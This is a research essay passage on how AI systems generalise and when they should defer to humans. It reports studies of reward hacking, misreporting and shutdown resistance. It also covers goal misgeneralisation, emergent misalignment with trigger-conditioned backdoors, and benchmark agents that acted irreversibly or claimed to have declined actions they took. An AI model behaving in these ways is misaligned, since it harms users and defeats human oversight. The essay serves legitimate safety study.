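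Concepts can also stop fitting. Suppose the firm moves to software that stores everything anyone types in one long record, instead of separate files, and assembles documents from it on request. "Delete the old drafts" no longer has a definite meaning, because the drafts share most of their sentences with the final contract. In episode *18* of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2022), Stuart Armstrong discusses how an AI could extend its concepts sensibly in such cases. One example is mass. In relativity, two quantities could be called mass, one that grows with speed and one that doesn't. At motorway speeds they differ by about four parts in a thousand trillion, so ordinary weighing could not have shown which one people meant.

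### Equal on the test, different elsewhere

When only the inputs change, a model may fail because the rule it learned matches the right one only on inputs like those in training. D'Amour and colleagues showed in 2020 that this happens easily. They called a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data but behave differently on other data.

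Researchers trained 50 copies of one image classifier on the same photographs with the same settings, changing only the random numbers used in training. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary test photographs, but their accuracy varied far more on pixelated ones. Similarly, copies of a classifier that looks for eye disease in pictures of the retina were about equally accurate on pictures from familiar cameras, but their accuracy varied more on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data.

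A developer who picks the copy with the best test score therefore leaves its behaviour on pixelated photographs largely to chance. If she thinks of pixelation, she can easily fix this by testing all 50 copies on pixelated photographs and keeping the best, but it is harder to guard against changes that nobody has thought of.

### Water birds

The classifier that recognises water birds by the water behind them has also learned a rule that agrees with the right one only most of the time. We can apply the test that Ebtekar and colleagues suggest by working out roughly what their ideal learner, Solomonoff induction, would do with the pictures researchers usually use. Sagawa and colleagues made these in 2020 by pasting birds onto new backgrounds. In 95 per cent of the 4,795 training pictures, the background matches the bird. In the other 240, a water bird is on land or a land bird is on water.

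If every background had matched its bird, the rules "look at the bird" and "look at the background" would have fitted the pictures equally well, and the ideal learner would have favoured whichever took less code. That could easily be the background rule, since recognising water is simpler than telling a gull from a crow, and the fault would then lie in the data.

The 240 exceptions give a rule that recognises the bird an advantage over one that relies on the background. A predictor that gives a probability of 95 per cent to the answer the background suggests loses 0.07 bits on each matching picture and 4.3 bits on each exception, or about 1,370 bits in all. A rule that always recognised the bird would lose nothing. Each extra bit of code halves a rule's starting weight, so the ideal learner would eventually give the bird rule more weight even if it took up to roughly a thousand bits more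 code than the background rule.

A thousand bits is about 125 letters of text, too few to describe from scratch what every water bird looks like, so a learner confined to these pictures might reasonably rely on the background. But if the learner's vantage point includes the web, a short command can fetch a large collection of labelled bird photographs, and the bird rule then takes few bits to state. A model that had such a collection and still judged by the water would have a faulty algorithm.

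*Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (2026) points out that, in sorting tasks, the classic mathematical limit on the ideal learner's errors is small only if the inputs and the sorting rule are both simple. A simple rule can tell black-and-white films from colour ones, but any realistic account of what films contain is very complicated, so the classic limit allows many errors. The paper proves that another measure of the total error grows no faster than a polynomial in the complexity of the sorting rule, regardless of how complex the inputs are.

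### A competent agent with the wrong goal

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a reward that was correct throughout training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a computer game in which a character jumps over obstacles and earns its reward by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent still cleared the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end.

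Getting the coin and getting to the end had earned the same reward in every training level. The researchers call the result *goal misgeneralisation*, because the agent's skills carried over to the new levels but the intended goal did not. This can do more damage than a general breakdown. If a robot falls over in an unfamiliar building, it delivers nothing, but if it walks well and has the wrong goal, it could deliver a patient's medicine to the wrong ward.

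As with the birds, a few exceptions helped. When the researchers placed the coin at random in as few as 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent went for it noticeably more often. But someone had to realise that the coin's position mattered, and a less tidy task may contain thousands of such coincidences.

### Emergent misalignment

Language models can generalise from their training much more broadly than anyone intended. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples. The 6,000 examples were programming requests answered with code that contained security holes the user hadn't been told about. When the researchers then asked the model about other things, about 20 per cent of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, whereas the original model gave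 no misaligned answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the results: advice that users electrocute themselves, suggestions to use violence to make quick cash, and arguments for wiping out humanity.

The insecure answers fit the narrow lesson "write insecure code" and also the broad lesson "be an assistant that harms people". A further experiment suggests that the apparent intention behind the code helped determine which lesson the models learned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that models largely stayed well behaved when the same faulty code was presented as material for a computer security course. In another version, the training answers were insecure only if the request contained a particular trigger, and the resulting model gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present.

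One explanation is that a language model has learned to imitate many kinds of character, and that bad examples strengthen a malicious one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tests this by examining the model's internal activity. Four unrelated kinds of bad training data drew on the same few directions in that activity, and these directions were present before fine-tuning. Removing activity along them throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding activity along them to a model with no bad training produced misalignment of up to 45.4 per cent.

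Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also trace the effect to the original model. The activity a question produced in the model before fine-tuning predicted how misaligned the answer would be afterwards. They tried different training schedules but found no strong example of one that taught the narrow task equally well while leaving the model better behaved elsewhere. Copies of D'Amour's image classifiers differed by chance in how they treated unfamiliar pictures, but here the model's existing bias seems to have pushed every run towards the broad lesson.

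Earlier training can strengthen that tendency. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) studied lessons meant to apply only after a certain opening text. It found that these lessons spread further beyond that context if earlier training had changed the model's default character, even when that training had taught something quite different.

Besides the character theory, there are explanations that stress the intention implied by the data and others that stress the training process. Domingues and colleagues caution that these rival explanations rest on different models, data and training methods, so nobody has properly tested them against each other.

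### How robust the effect is

Other researchers have reproduced emergent misalignment, sometimes at higher rates. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent. But the size of the effect depends heavily on the model and on how researchers measure it.

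Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on each of thirteen data sets known to cause the effect. They tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, with 3,202 test items. To keep narrow lessons out of the results, they dropped items from the subject a model had been trained on. They measured each change as a share of the room left for getting worse:

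shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

A rise from 50 to 60 per cent counts as a shift of 0.2. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. It was close to zero for models trained on good answers to the same requests, so the bad answers, rather than the extra training, caused the shift.

Training on insecure code, the original method, gave these models an average score of 0.00 on the original eight questions, but it also made them more discriminatory, with a shift of 0.18. Someone who relied only on the original questions would have concluded that the training had no effect.

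The two extreme scores may have other explanations. Ministral-3-14B also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may have been plain mistakes. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method left an important part of 48 of its 64 layers untouched, so the training may have changed too little of the model for it to learn the bad behavior.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested whether good examples can undo the damage. They trained a model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. Just 40 safe examples seemed to cure the model, and the second round of risky advice had little effect. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, which made the cure look far better than it was. When they made the lengths similar, the quick cure largely disappeared and the second round of risky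 advice took effect again.

The evidence supports the claim that narrow training can change a model's behaviour broadly, but it is not enough to estimate how often this happens in general.

### Unexpected lessons from harmless data

Training on harmless examples can also change a model's behavior broadly. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model to use outdated names for birds. It then behaved as if it were in the nineteenth century, for example by naming the electric telegraph as a major recent invention. They also wrote 90 individually harmless facts that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. A model trained on these facts took on Hitler's character and became broadly misaligned.

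Another of their experiments comes close to Goodman's riddle. They trained a model on the kindly goals of the Terminator in the second Terminator film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it switched to the murderous goals of the first film's Terminator, which this training had not included. Most dates are unlikely conditions for a network to learn, but this model already knew the films, which link 1984 to the murderous Terminator.

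*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) reproduces a related result in a version of Qwen3-14B trained only to connect numbers with cities. Asked for a place related to the number 91, for example, the model learned to answer "Danzig", the German name of a city now in Poland. The training examples contained no political text, but the model began to bring up German nationalism and Nazi-era history without being asked.

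Such data sets are hard to spot by reading them. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches for them automatically and collected 6,575. Each one reads like ordinary training material but makes a model more likely to do something unrelated, such as resist being shut down. Machine-learning researchers who were asked to predict the side effects of 64 data sets were right in 63 per cent of trials, where guessing would have given 50 per cent. A leading language model was right 86 per cent of the time.

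The search deliberately favoured data that would surprise people, so the collection doesn't show how common such effects are in ordinary training. They do occur by accident, though. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a data set of business skills had made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest, which the company took into account when it trained Opus 4.8. The language model's 86 per cent is encouraging because it means these side effects follow patterns that a learner can pick up, so developers may be able to screen training data for side effects they wouldn't notice themselves.

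### How optimising creates its own shift

In all these cases, somebody changed the situation or the training data. A system that optimises can also move itself into unfamiliar territory.

Suppose a reward model scores 1,000 actions that were equally common in its training data. It scores 999 of them correctly, and the best of these is worth 1. It gives the last action a score of 2, although that action is worth −10. The average error is only 12/1,000 = 0.012, but a system that picks the action with the highest score will pick the last one every time. It gets −10 when it could have had 1, so its regret is 11.

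The error was rare in the data only because the action was rare. Developers usually try to keep a system close to its earlier behaviour by penalising it for departing from that behaviour. Under the standard penalty, the best policy picks each action with a probability proportional to

old probability × e^(score/β),

where a larger β means a stronger penalty. The table shows what happens if 500 of the other actions are worth 1 and 499 are worth 0.

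| Penalty | Chance of the last action | Average predicted score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| β = 1 | 0.4% | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| β = 0.5 | 1.3% | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| β = 0.2 | 22.8% | 1.22 | −1.51 |
| β = 0.1 | 97.8% | 1.98 | −9.76 |

A little optimisation helps because it moves the system from actions worth 0 to actions worth 1, but too much is disastrous. The predicted score rises with each row of the table, so a developer who watched only that score would think the system was steadily improving.

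In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), Fluri, Lang and colleagues prove that regret will be low if a reward model's average error is low enough for the data distribution in question. But however small the average error, there are realistic data distributions for which a reward model can have that error and still lead to high regret. They also show that similar problems remain when developers use penalties like the one in the table.

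The 1,000 actions illustrate both results. The system picks a bad action over the best one only if the reward model overrates the bad action or underrates the best one. The regret can't exceed the sum of these two errors, which can't exceed the total error over all the actions, 1,000 × 0.012 = 12. To guarantee a regret below 0.1, the average error would have to be below 0.0001. If the last action made up only one in a million of the training examples, the average error would fall to 0.000012, but the regret would still be 11. A language model can give far more than a million different answers, so the guarantee is of little use in practice.

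A bad reward function may need little human feedback to repair. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) gives the example of self-driving cars rewarded for the average speed of traffic, which could learn to keep it high by blocking the slip roads onto a motorway. The paper's method lets a system optimise the flawed reward, then asks people to choose between its behaviour and that of a safer system. It uses their choices to correct the reward function, mainly by lowering rewards that are too high. On tasks designed to provoke such failures, this took far fewer comparisons than learning a reward function from scratch.

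The method works because the optimiser finds the errors that matter. In the example with 1,000 actions, a person who saw the system take the last action could correct the one bad score. However, the system has to take the bad action somewhere before anyone can object to it, which is acceptable in a simulation but not on a real motorway.

### Whether values generalise worse than facts

Armstrong (2026), in *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, argues that AI can't be made safe unless it can extend human values correctly to situations nobody has met. He thinks this is harder than extending factual knowledge, because observations can expose factual errors but not wrong values. An agent that misjudges a jump falls into a pit, and it can revise or drop a concept that predicts badly. An AI might find that it can predict the world well without the concept of a human being, but we wouldn't want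 it to drop that concept from its values.

CoinRun fits this argument well. Bad jumping lowered the agent's reward in every level, but pursuing the wrong goal never did, so the agent learned to jump without learning to pursue the coin. When training included a few levels with the coin in a different place, the agent did learn the right goal, because pursuing the wrong one in those levels lowered its reward.

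Factual errors can also go uncorrected. If an assistant deletes a folder and the accounts break at the end of the month, it may never find out. No experiment reveals what a particular customer would have done if she had got a refund. The model trained on old bird names was wrong about which century it was in, and nothing in its training contradicted this. In Domingues and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.3-70B's shift towards making things up was 0.41, compared with 0.31 for abusive answers and 0.28 for dangerous ones. The comparison is rough, since a model may make things up because it has become less honest, but it gives no sign that factual accuracy survives bad training better than decent behaviour does.

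People also correct each other's values, and they can correct an assistant's. For example, the owner can say that she wanted the drafts kept. *Value learning*, an introduction to the subject, treats human values as something for an AI to research, much as an anthropologist would. On this view, a more capable AI would do this research better, so this part of safety would improve with ability. The introduction acknowledges that human values can change and that the AI could influence them. Armstrong replies that an AI could work out what people value and still pursue something else, so from the start its goals must include the ability to extend values.

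Values do differ from facts when our concepts no longer fit the situation. Once the firm's new software no longer uses files, nobody can work out from evidence about the software what "delete the old drafts" ought to mean. The owner may not know either until someone asks her, and several answers might be reasonable. A factual question usually has an answer that doesn't depend on anybody's decision, even if no one can find it. I think this is the best part of Armstrong's case. It applies to fewer situations than his general claim, but they may include some of the most important ones, such as deciding how to treat a new kind of mind.

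### Problems whose answers can be checked

Armstrong also believes that current AI models lack *strong generalisation*, by which he means the ability to work towards a goal in a truly new situation without losing track of what is going on. In his view, models recombine a huge number of examples, and engineers patch the models' failures one at a time.

Armstrong tried a puzzle on Claude Fable 5 in which a man grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and argues that this fellow isn't really human, being small, pale and a bit stupid. The model linked the puzzle to a story about the philosopher Diogenes, who held up a plucked chicken to mock Plato's definition of man as a featherless biped, but its answer didn't include the possibility that the fellow was a chicken. Armstrong admits that the wording was misleading and says that this was the point. Many people would also have assumed that the fellow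 was human, so the puzzle is weak evidence that this failure is specific to AI.

The mathematical results of November 2026 are much stronger evidence for the opposite conclusion. Andreas Maier describes one of them in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4* (2026). The method taught in schools takes about *n*³ steps to multiply two *n*-by-*n* grids of numbers. Decades of work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that it is exactly 9/4. A system that only repeated what experts believed would not have reached this answer.

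Early that month, an AI research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers, on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, one of the conjecture's two namesakes, reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that a proof-checking program has certified the proof and human experts have understood it.

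These proofs are hard to reconcile with the claim that models can only rearrange what they have seen, unless "rearranging" also describes what human mathematicians do. A defender of Armstrong's view can reply that the task was familiar even though the theorems were new. Models train on huge numbers of mathematical problems, and every proof follows the same rules of logic. Of the changes described earlier, this is a change in the inputs that leaves the relation between a proof and its correctness the same.

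Mathematics also has the great advantage that a program can check an answer. Suppose a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a correct proof at each attempt. If it makes 5,000 independent attempts and a checker rejects every wrong one, it has a 99.3 per cent chance of finding a correct proof. Without a checker, it would have to pick one attempt blindly and would have a 0.1 per cent chance of being right. Checking can thus turn a modest ability to guess well into a reliable result, but it can't replace generalisation, because a system that wrote symbols at random would never get near a 1 in 1,000 chance.

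No such checker exists for whether the owner would have wanted a draft kept. She can answer a few such questions a day, but not 5,000. A reward model can evaluate as many as needed, but it makes mistakes. If 1 in 1,000 of the system's proposals is right, and the reward model accepts every right one but also 1 in 1,000 of the wrong ones, then about half of the proposals it accepts will be wrong.

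## Acting well when the inference may be wrong

An assistant that isn't sure what the owner wants could show her its most important proposals before acting on them. Whether it has reason to do so depends on how much it trusts her judgement compared with its own.

### When it pays to ask

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this choice as a game between a robot and a human. The robot tries to do what is best for the human but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once without consulting the human, or it can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. It can also switch itself off, which is worth 0.

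Suppose an action is worth +10 to the owner with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If she always judges correctly, she allows the action only when it is good, so asking her first is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she errs 40 per cent of the time, the chance that the action is good and she allows it is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the chance that it is bad and she allows it is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Asking is then worth (0.36 − 0.16) × 10 = 2, no more than acting at once.

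More generally, let *p* be the probability that the action is good and *e* the probability that she misjudges it. Acting is worth 10 × (2*p* − 1) and asking is worth 10 × (*p* − *e*), so the assistant should ask if *e* is less than 1 − *p*, the probability that the action is bad.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always judges correctly, waiting is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, whatever the robot believes, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. A human who pressed the switch at random would give the robot no reason to wait. They also say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't defer to the child, because the car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

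### When the system is wrongly confident

Suppose a misspecified model has made the assistant 99 per cent sure that the action is good, when the real chance is still 60 per cent. The assistant calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and that asking the owner, who errs only 2 per cent of the time, is worth 9.7. It therefore stops asking, because it trusts its own judgement more than hers. In reality, acting is worth 2 and asking would be worth 5.8.

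Deference therefore protects people only while the system's uncertainty is well founded. The assistant has to infer both *p* and *e* from past cases and can get either wrong. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Carey's result that a wrong starting belief about a person's values or rationality can lead an agent to reject correction, even in a framework designed to make it defer.

Making the system doubt everything is a poor remedy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that exaggerated uncertainty strengthens a robot's incentive to wait for the human's decision but makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They also assume that this decision is the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. If it has other sources, it may do better by disabling its off switch, consulting them and deciding for itself.

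Private information can also lead an agent to resist being switched off, even if it has the right goals, according to a finding by Garber and colleagues reported in *The Oversight Game* (2025). For example, an assistant that has read files its owner hasn't seen may resist because it expects her to misjudge what to do with them. This is a serious problem for a method meant to control systems that know more than their users.

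*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that the result applies only to an agent already trying to serve the human, which developers don't know how to guarantee. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a small set of separate goals, rather than doubt about what people want, to make an agent accept correction. Such an agent still has to predict the effects of its actions. The paper counts an off switch as working if waiting for a human's "off" would actually lead to the agent being off, and an agent with a poor world model could break the switch without realising it.

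### Choosing what to ask

Even an assistant that asks questions can waste them. A yes-or-no question gives one bit of information on average if both answers are equally likely, but only about 0.08 bits if the assistant assigns 99 per cent probability to one answer. An assistant that is confident in a wrong answer will therefore ask about something else instead of checking it.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses this problem in robots that learn from demonstrations. Suppose someone guides a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee and carefully avoids a laptop, but gives little attention to how close the cup comes to a person. The robot may conclude that closeness to people doesn't matter. A standard method starts from this conclusion, so it uses its first questions to undo the mistake.

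The new method represents what the user wants as a weighted sum of features, such as the distance to the laptop. It uses an earlier technique to sort the features into those the user taught well, those the user neglected and those irrelevant to the task. The robot keeps the estimated weights of the well-taught features, discards those of the neglected ones and assumes the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then shows the user two possible movements and asks which is better, choosing the pair that should reduce its uncertainty most. Since it is now most uncertain about the neglected features, the movements usually differ in those. The robot can also tell the user which feature to concentrate on.

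In simulations covering 20 combinations of tasks and neglected features, the movements that the robot rated highest scored better on the user's true reward function than those chosen by the standard method. The average improvement was 13.0 per cent after five questions and 11.3 per cent after ten. The largest improvement was 30.8 per cent, after four questions. In a study with 12 people, the new starting point and the explanations each helped, and they helped more together. But the researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so the study didn't test whether the robot could find them.

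In simulation, the explanations helped at first when only one feature had been neglected, but the results later got worse. Someone who thinks only about the distance to a person doesn't show how to balance it against the distance to the laptop. One participant likewise reported being unsure how much priority to give the feature.

Like other methods that fix the features in advance, this one misses any feature the designers left out, and the robot will never ask about it. So induction is still needed to list what might matter and to judge which parts of the teaching to trust.

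### Assuming the worst plausible case

An agent can also be cautious about possibilities that nobody has thought to ask about. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that considers a huge range of possible worlds and updates the probability of each as it learns. To choose an action, it does the following:

1. It lists the possible worlds from most to least probable, stopping when their total probability exceeds a chosen level β.
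2. For each policy, it finds the world on the list in which that policy would do worst.
3. It follows the policy whose worst case is best.
4. If every policy's worst case is worth zero, it hands the decision to a *mentor*, who may be a trusted human or another system. It also does so at random times, more often when the mentor seems likely to do much better.

The table shows invented rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the folder of old drafts.

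| Possible world | Probability | Delete the folder | Leave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing depends on the folder | 90% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| The accounts depend on it | 8% | 0 | 0.6 |
| The drive is failing and everything will be lost | 2% | 0 | 0 |

An agent that took the average would delete the folder, because deleting it is worth 0.81 on average and leaving it about 0.59. With β at 95 per cent, the pessimistic agent considers the top two worlds. The worst case is 0 for deleting and 0.6 for leaving, so it leaves the folder. With β at 99 per cent, it considers all three worlds. Both actions could then be worth 0, so it calls the mentor.

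The main safety result, about *precedent*, covers any event that hasn't happened yet and that a program can recognise, within certain limits on time and memory, from what the agent has seen and done. For any such event, if β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the first to cause it. The designers don't need to have described the event, or even thought of it.

The proof deliberately uses grue-like hypotheses. For any such event, one of the possible worlds is a twin of the real one, identical until the event happens but with zero reward forever afterwards. No observation before the event can distinguish the twin from the real world, so the ratio of their probabilities stays fixed. If β is high enough to keep the twin on the list, causing the event is worth zero in the worst case, so the agent does something else or calls the mentor.

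The chance that the agent ever breaks a particular precedent by itself is at most

(1 − β) / (*c* × *w*),

where *w* is the starting probability of the real world and *c* is the twin's starting probability as a fraction of *w*. If *w* is 1 per cent and *c* is one in a thousand, then keeping this chance below 1 per cent requires a β of 99.99999 per cent. A long period in which the mentor makes all the decisions can raise *w* and so make the requirement less extreme.

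Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run such an agent does at least as well as its mentor and asks for help less and less often. It can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin between an action worth 1 and another worth 0.5, the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time. But the proof doesn't show how long this learning takes, and nobody can run the full method on a realistic problem.

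The guarantee holds only if the real world is one of the worlds the agent considers. It also prevents only disasters that the mentor won't cause. Trusting the mentor is itself an induction, because people can judge a mentor only by its behavior in past situations.

### Golden handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* describes a simpler way to make an agent avoid novelty. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it initially believes they could be as low as −L, for some large L. As it collects good rewards, it becomes confident that familiar situations are safe. It still believes a new situation could bring −L, and it has little to gain from one because its rewards are already near the top of the range, so it has good reason to stay with what is familiar.

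Apart from these beliefs, the agent simply maximises its expected reward. A mentor takes over whenever the predicted value falls to −1 or below. Suppose L is 999 and the agent expects either a reward of 1 forever or, with probability *q*, a reward of −999 forever. If receiving the top reward forever has a value of 1, the predicted value is 1 − 1,000*q*, so the mentor takes over if *q* reaches 0.2 per cent. The agent also gives mentors control for periods that start at random, so that it can learn from them. The chance of starting one falls from one in ten at step 1,000 to one in a hundred at step 1,000,000.

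The paper proves that the agent eventually matches or beats its best mentor almost all the time. Unlike the result for the pessimistic agent, this one includes a rate. The number of steps on which the agent does noticeably worse than that mentor grows roughly as *T*^(2/3), where *T* is the total number of steps, so the share of such steps shrinks towards zero. The paper also proves another safety result about precedent, which is that if L is large enough, the agent will never be the first to cause an event that has a short description.

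This would help with the assistant that learned to ask before deleting a folder only if the folder's name was English. "Deleting a folder with a Polish name" has a fairly short description, so if L is large enough, a mentor would have to make the first such deletion. However, a mentor would also have to make the first deletion of a folder with a green icon, because the agent can't distinguish good novelty from bad. The agent may also never succeed at a task that requires something no mentor can do.

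The required L also doubles with each extra bit in the event's description. Ignoring a constant factor, an event that takes 100 bits to describe, about a dozen letters of text, needs an L of around 10^30. The agent would then call a mentor over any chance of lasting disaster greater than about two in 10^30. The paper's limit on how often these safety handovers happen is proportional to L, and a limit this large doesn't show that they will be rare. The real number could be much lower, but finding out would take experiments, and the agent as defined can't be run because it isn't computable.

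A mentor may also take over too late. The agent could already have created a successor without the same constraints, and the mentor might be unable to stop it. Even without a successor, the mentor must deal with whatever situation the agent has produced, and the mentor's safe behaviour in ordinary situations is only inductive evidence that it can handle this one.

Both methods are also much better at stopping new kinds of action than at detecting when a familiar one has become harmful. An agent that has deleted eight-year-old invoices a thousand times still has a precedent for doing so after a new tax law requires firms to keep them.

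### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

A system that only makes predictions doesn't have to decide when to defer. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training such a system to estimate the probability that statements about the world are true, given its data. A separate program, which people can inspect, would control how the answers are used. It would withhold an answer if the predictor estimated that releasing it would add too much risk of harm.

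The training data would distinguish established facts from things people said. For example, if a website says the Earth is flat, the predictor learns that the claim appeared there and has to work out separately whether it is true. This is meant to stop the predictor from merely imitating people, including their goals and deceptions. The predictor would also be *disinterested*, meaning that training would never reward it for what happened after someone used its answers. It could predict that an announcement would cause panic, but it would not be rewarded for causing or preventing the panic.

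Bengio and colleagues argue that such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. To cause serious harm, a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and they expect very few possible predictors to do that. They prove that

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R,

where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with about the same training loss, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. These two figures are invented. The paper gives reasons to expect both R and C to be small but doesn't measure them for a real system.

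If the argument works, it removes an important reason to fear a predictor that is accurate in tests and misleading afterwards. It doesn't remove the problem of induction. Bengio and colleagues define honesty so that an honest predictor can still be wrong, and they leave open whether its data would be enough for it to recognise the relevant dangers. Their case for accuracy depends on several assumptions:

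- At least one correct causal model of the world is among those the predictor considers.
- As the data grow, they reveal everything about the causal model that observation could reveal.
- Future events follow the same causal mechanisms as past ones.
- The predictor understands questions about facts as people intend them, even on subjects where nearly all its data are things people said.

The assumption that future events will resemble past ones is a modern version of Hume's Uniformity Principle. Training can't prove it, but stating it is useful because people can then ask where it might fail.

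The predictor is also limited by its data. The two shops described earlier fit the same refund records, but refunding everyone keeps 72.5 per cent of customers in the first and 59 per cent in the second, while refunding nobody keeps 60 and 78 per cent. An honest predictor that finds the two accounts equally plausible will predict 65.75 per cent with refunds and 69 per cent without. Someone who acts on these averages will refuse refunds, which is a mistake if the first account is true. If someone asks about each account separately, the predictor has the advantage that it can report that both are equally plausible, and the shop can then run a trial.

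What people want is even harder to infer. Bengio and colleagues treat people's intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable, so the predictor can only infer how probable they are. They promise accuracy only for claims that are definitely true or false, such as the claim that the owner deleted a contract. There may be no definite answer to whether her old or new taste in letter-writing should count, so the predictor can't supply that normative assumption.

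### Whether current agents know when to stop

Most agents in use today have none of these mathematical guarantees, so it matters a lot whether they recognise ordinary warning signs. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AGENTABSTAIN* with 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated work environments. In one task of each pair, the agent should do what the user asks. The other task changes a single detail, such as removing a piece of information or making two records contradict each other, so that the agent should refuse or ask a question.

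An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that acts at random scores at most 25 per cent on average. The table shows some of the results for 17 models, in per cent.

| Model | Acted when it should | Held back when it should | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5 | 65.4 | 59.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5 | 79.0 | 59.4 |
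| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7 | 43.6 | 39.7 |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6 | 59.1 | 45.7 |

The two best models had the same overall score, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was much better at completing tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that held back correctly more often than it acted correctly. Agents did best when they lacked a necessary tool, with an average of 67 per cent of pairs correct, and worst when evidence conflicted, with 28 per cent.

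The models were no more careful when mistakes would matter more. They held back correctly in 58.5 per cent of tasks that involved changing something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 61.8 per cent of tasks that asked only for information. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In 2.6 per cent of the cases where an agent should have held back, it took the action and then told the user that it had declined.

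Many of these failures happen even when the agent has enough evidence. In the scenarios where the problem appeared only during the work, 74 per cent of the failures happened after a tool had shown the problem to the agent. Carrying on after seeing a conflict is a practical mistake that better training might correct.

General improvement in ability may not be enough to make models hold back when they should. A model that completed the ordinary version of a task was, if anything, slightly less likely to hold back correctly on the altered one. Later models in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families were better at acting but worse at holding back, while later Claude and Gemini models improved at holding back by 13 and 22 percentage points, respectively. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Companies have since released stronger ones, so these scores may understate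 what the best current agents can do.
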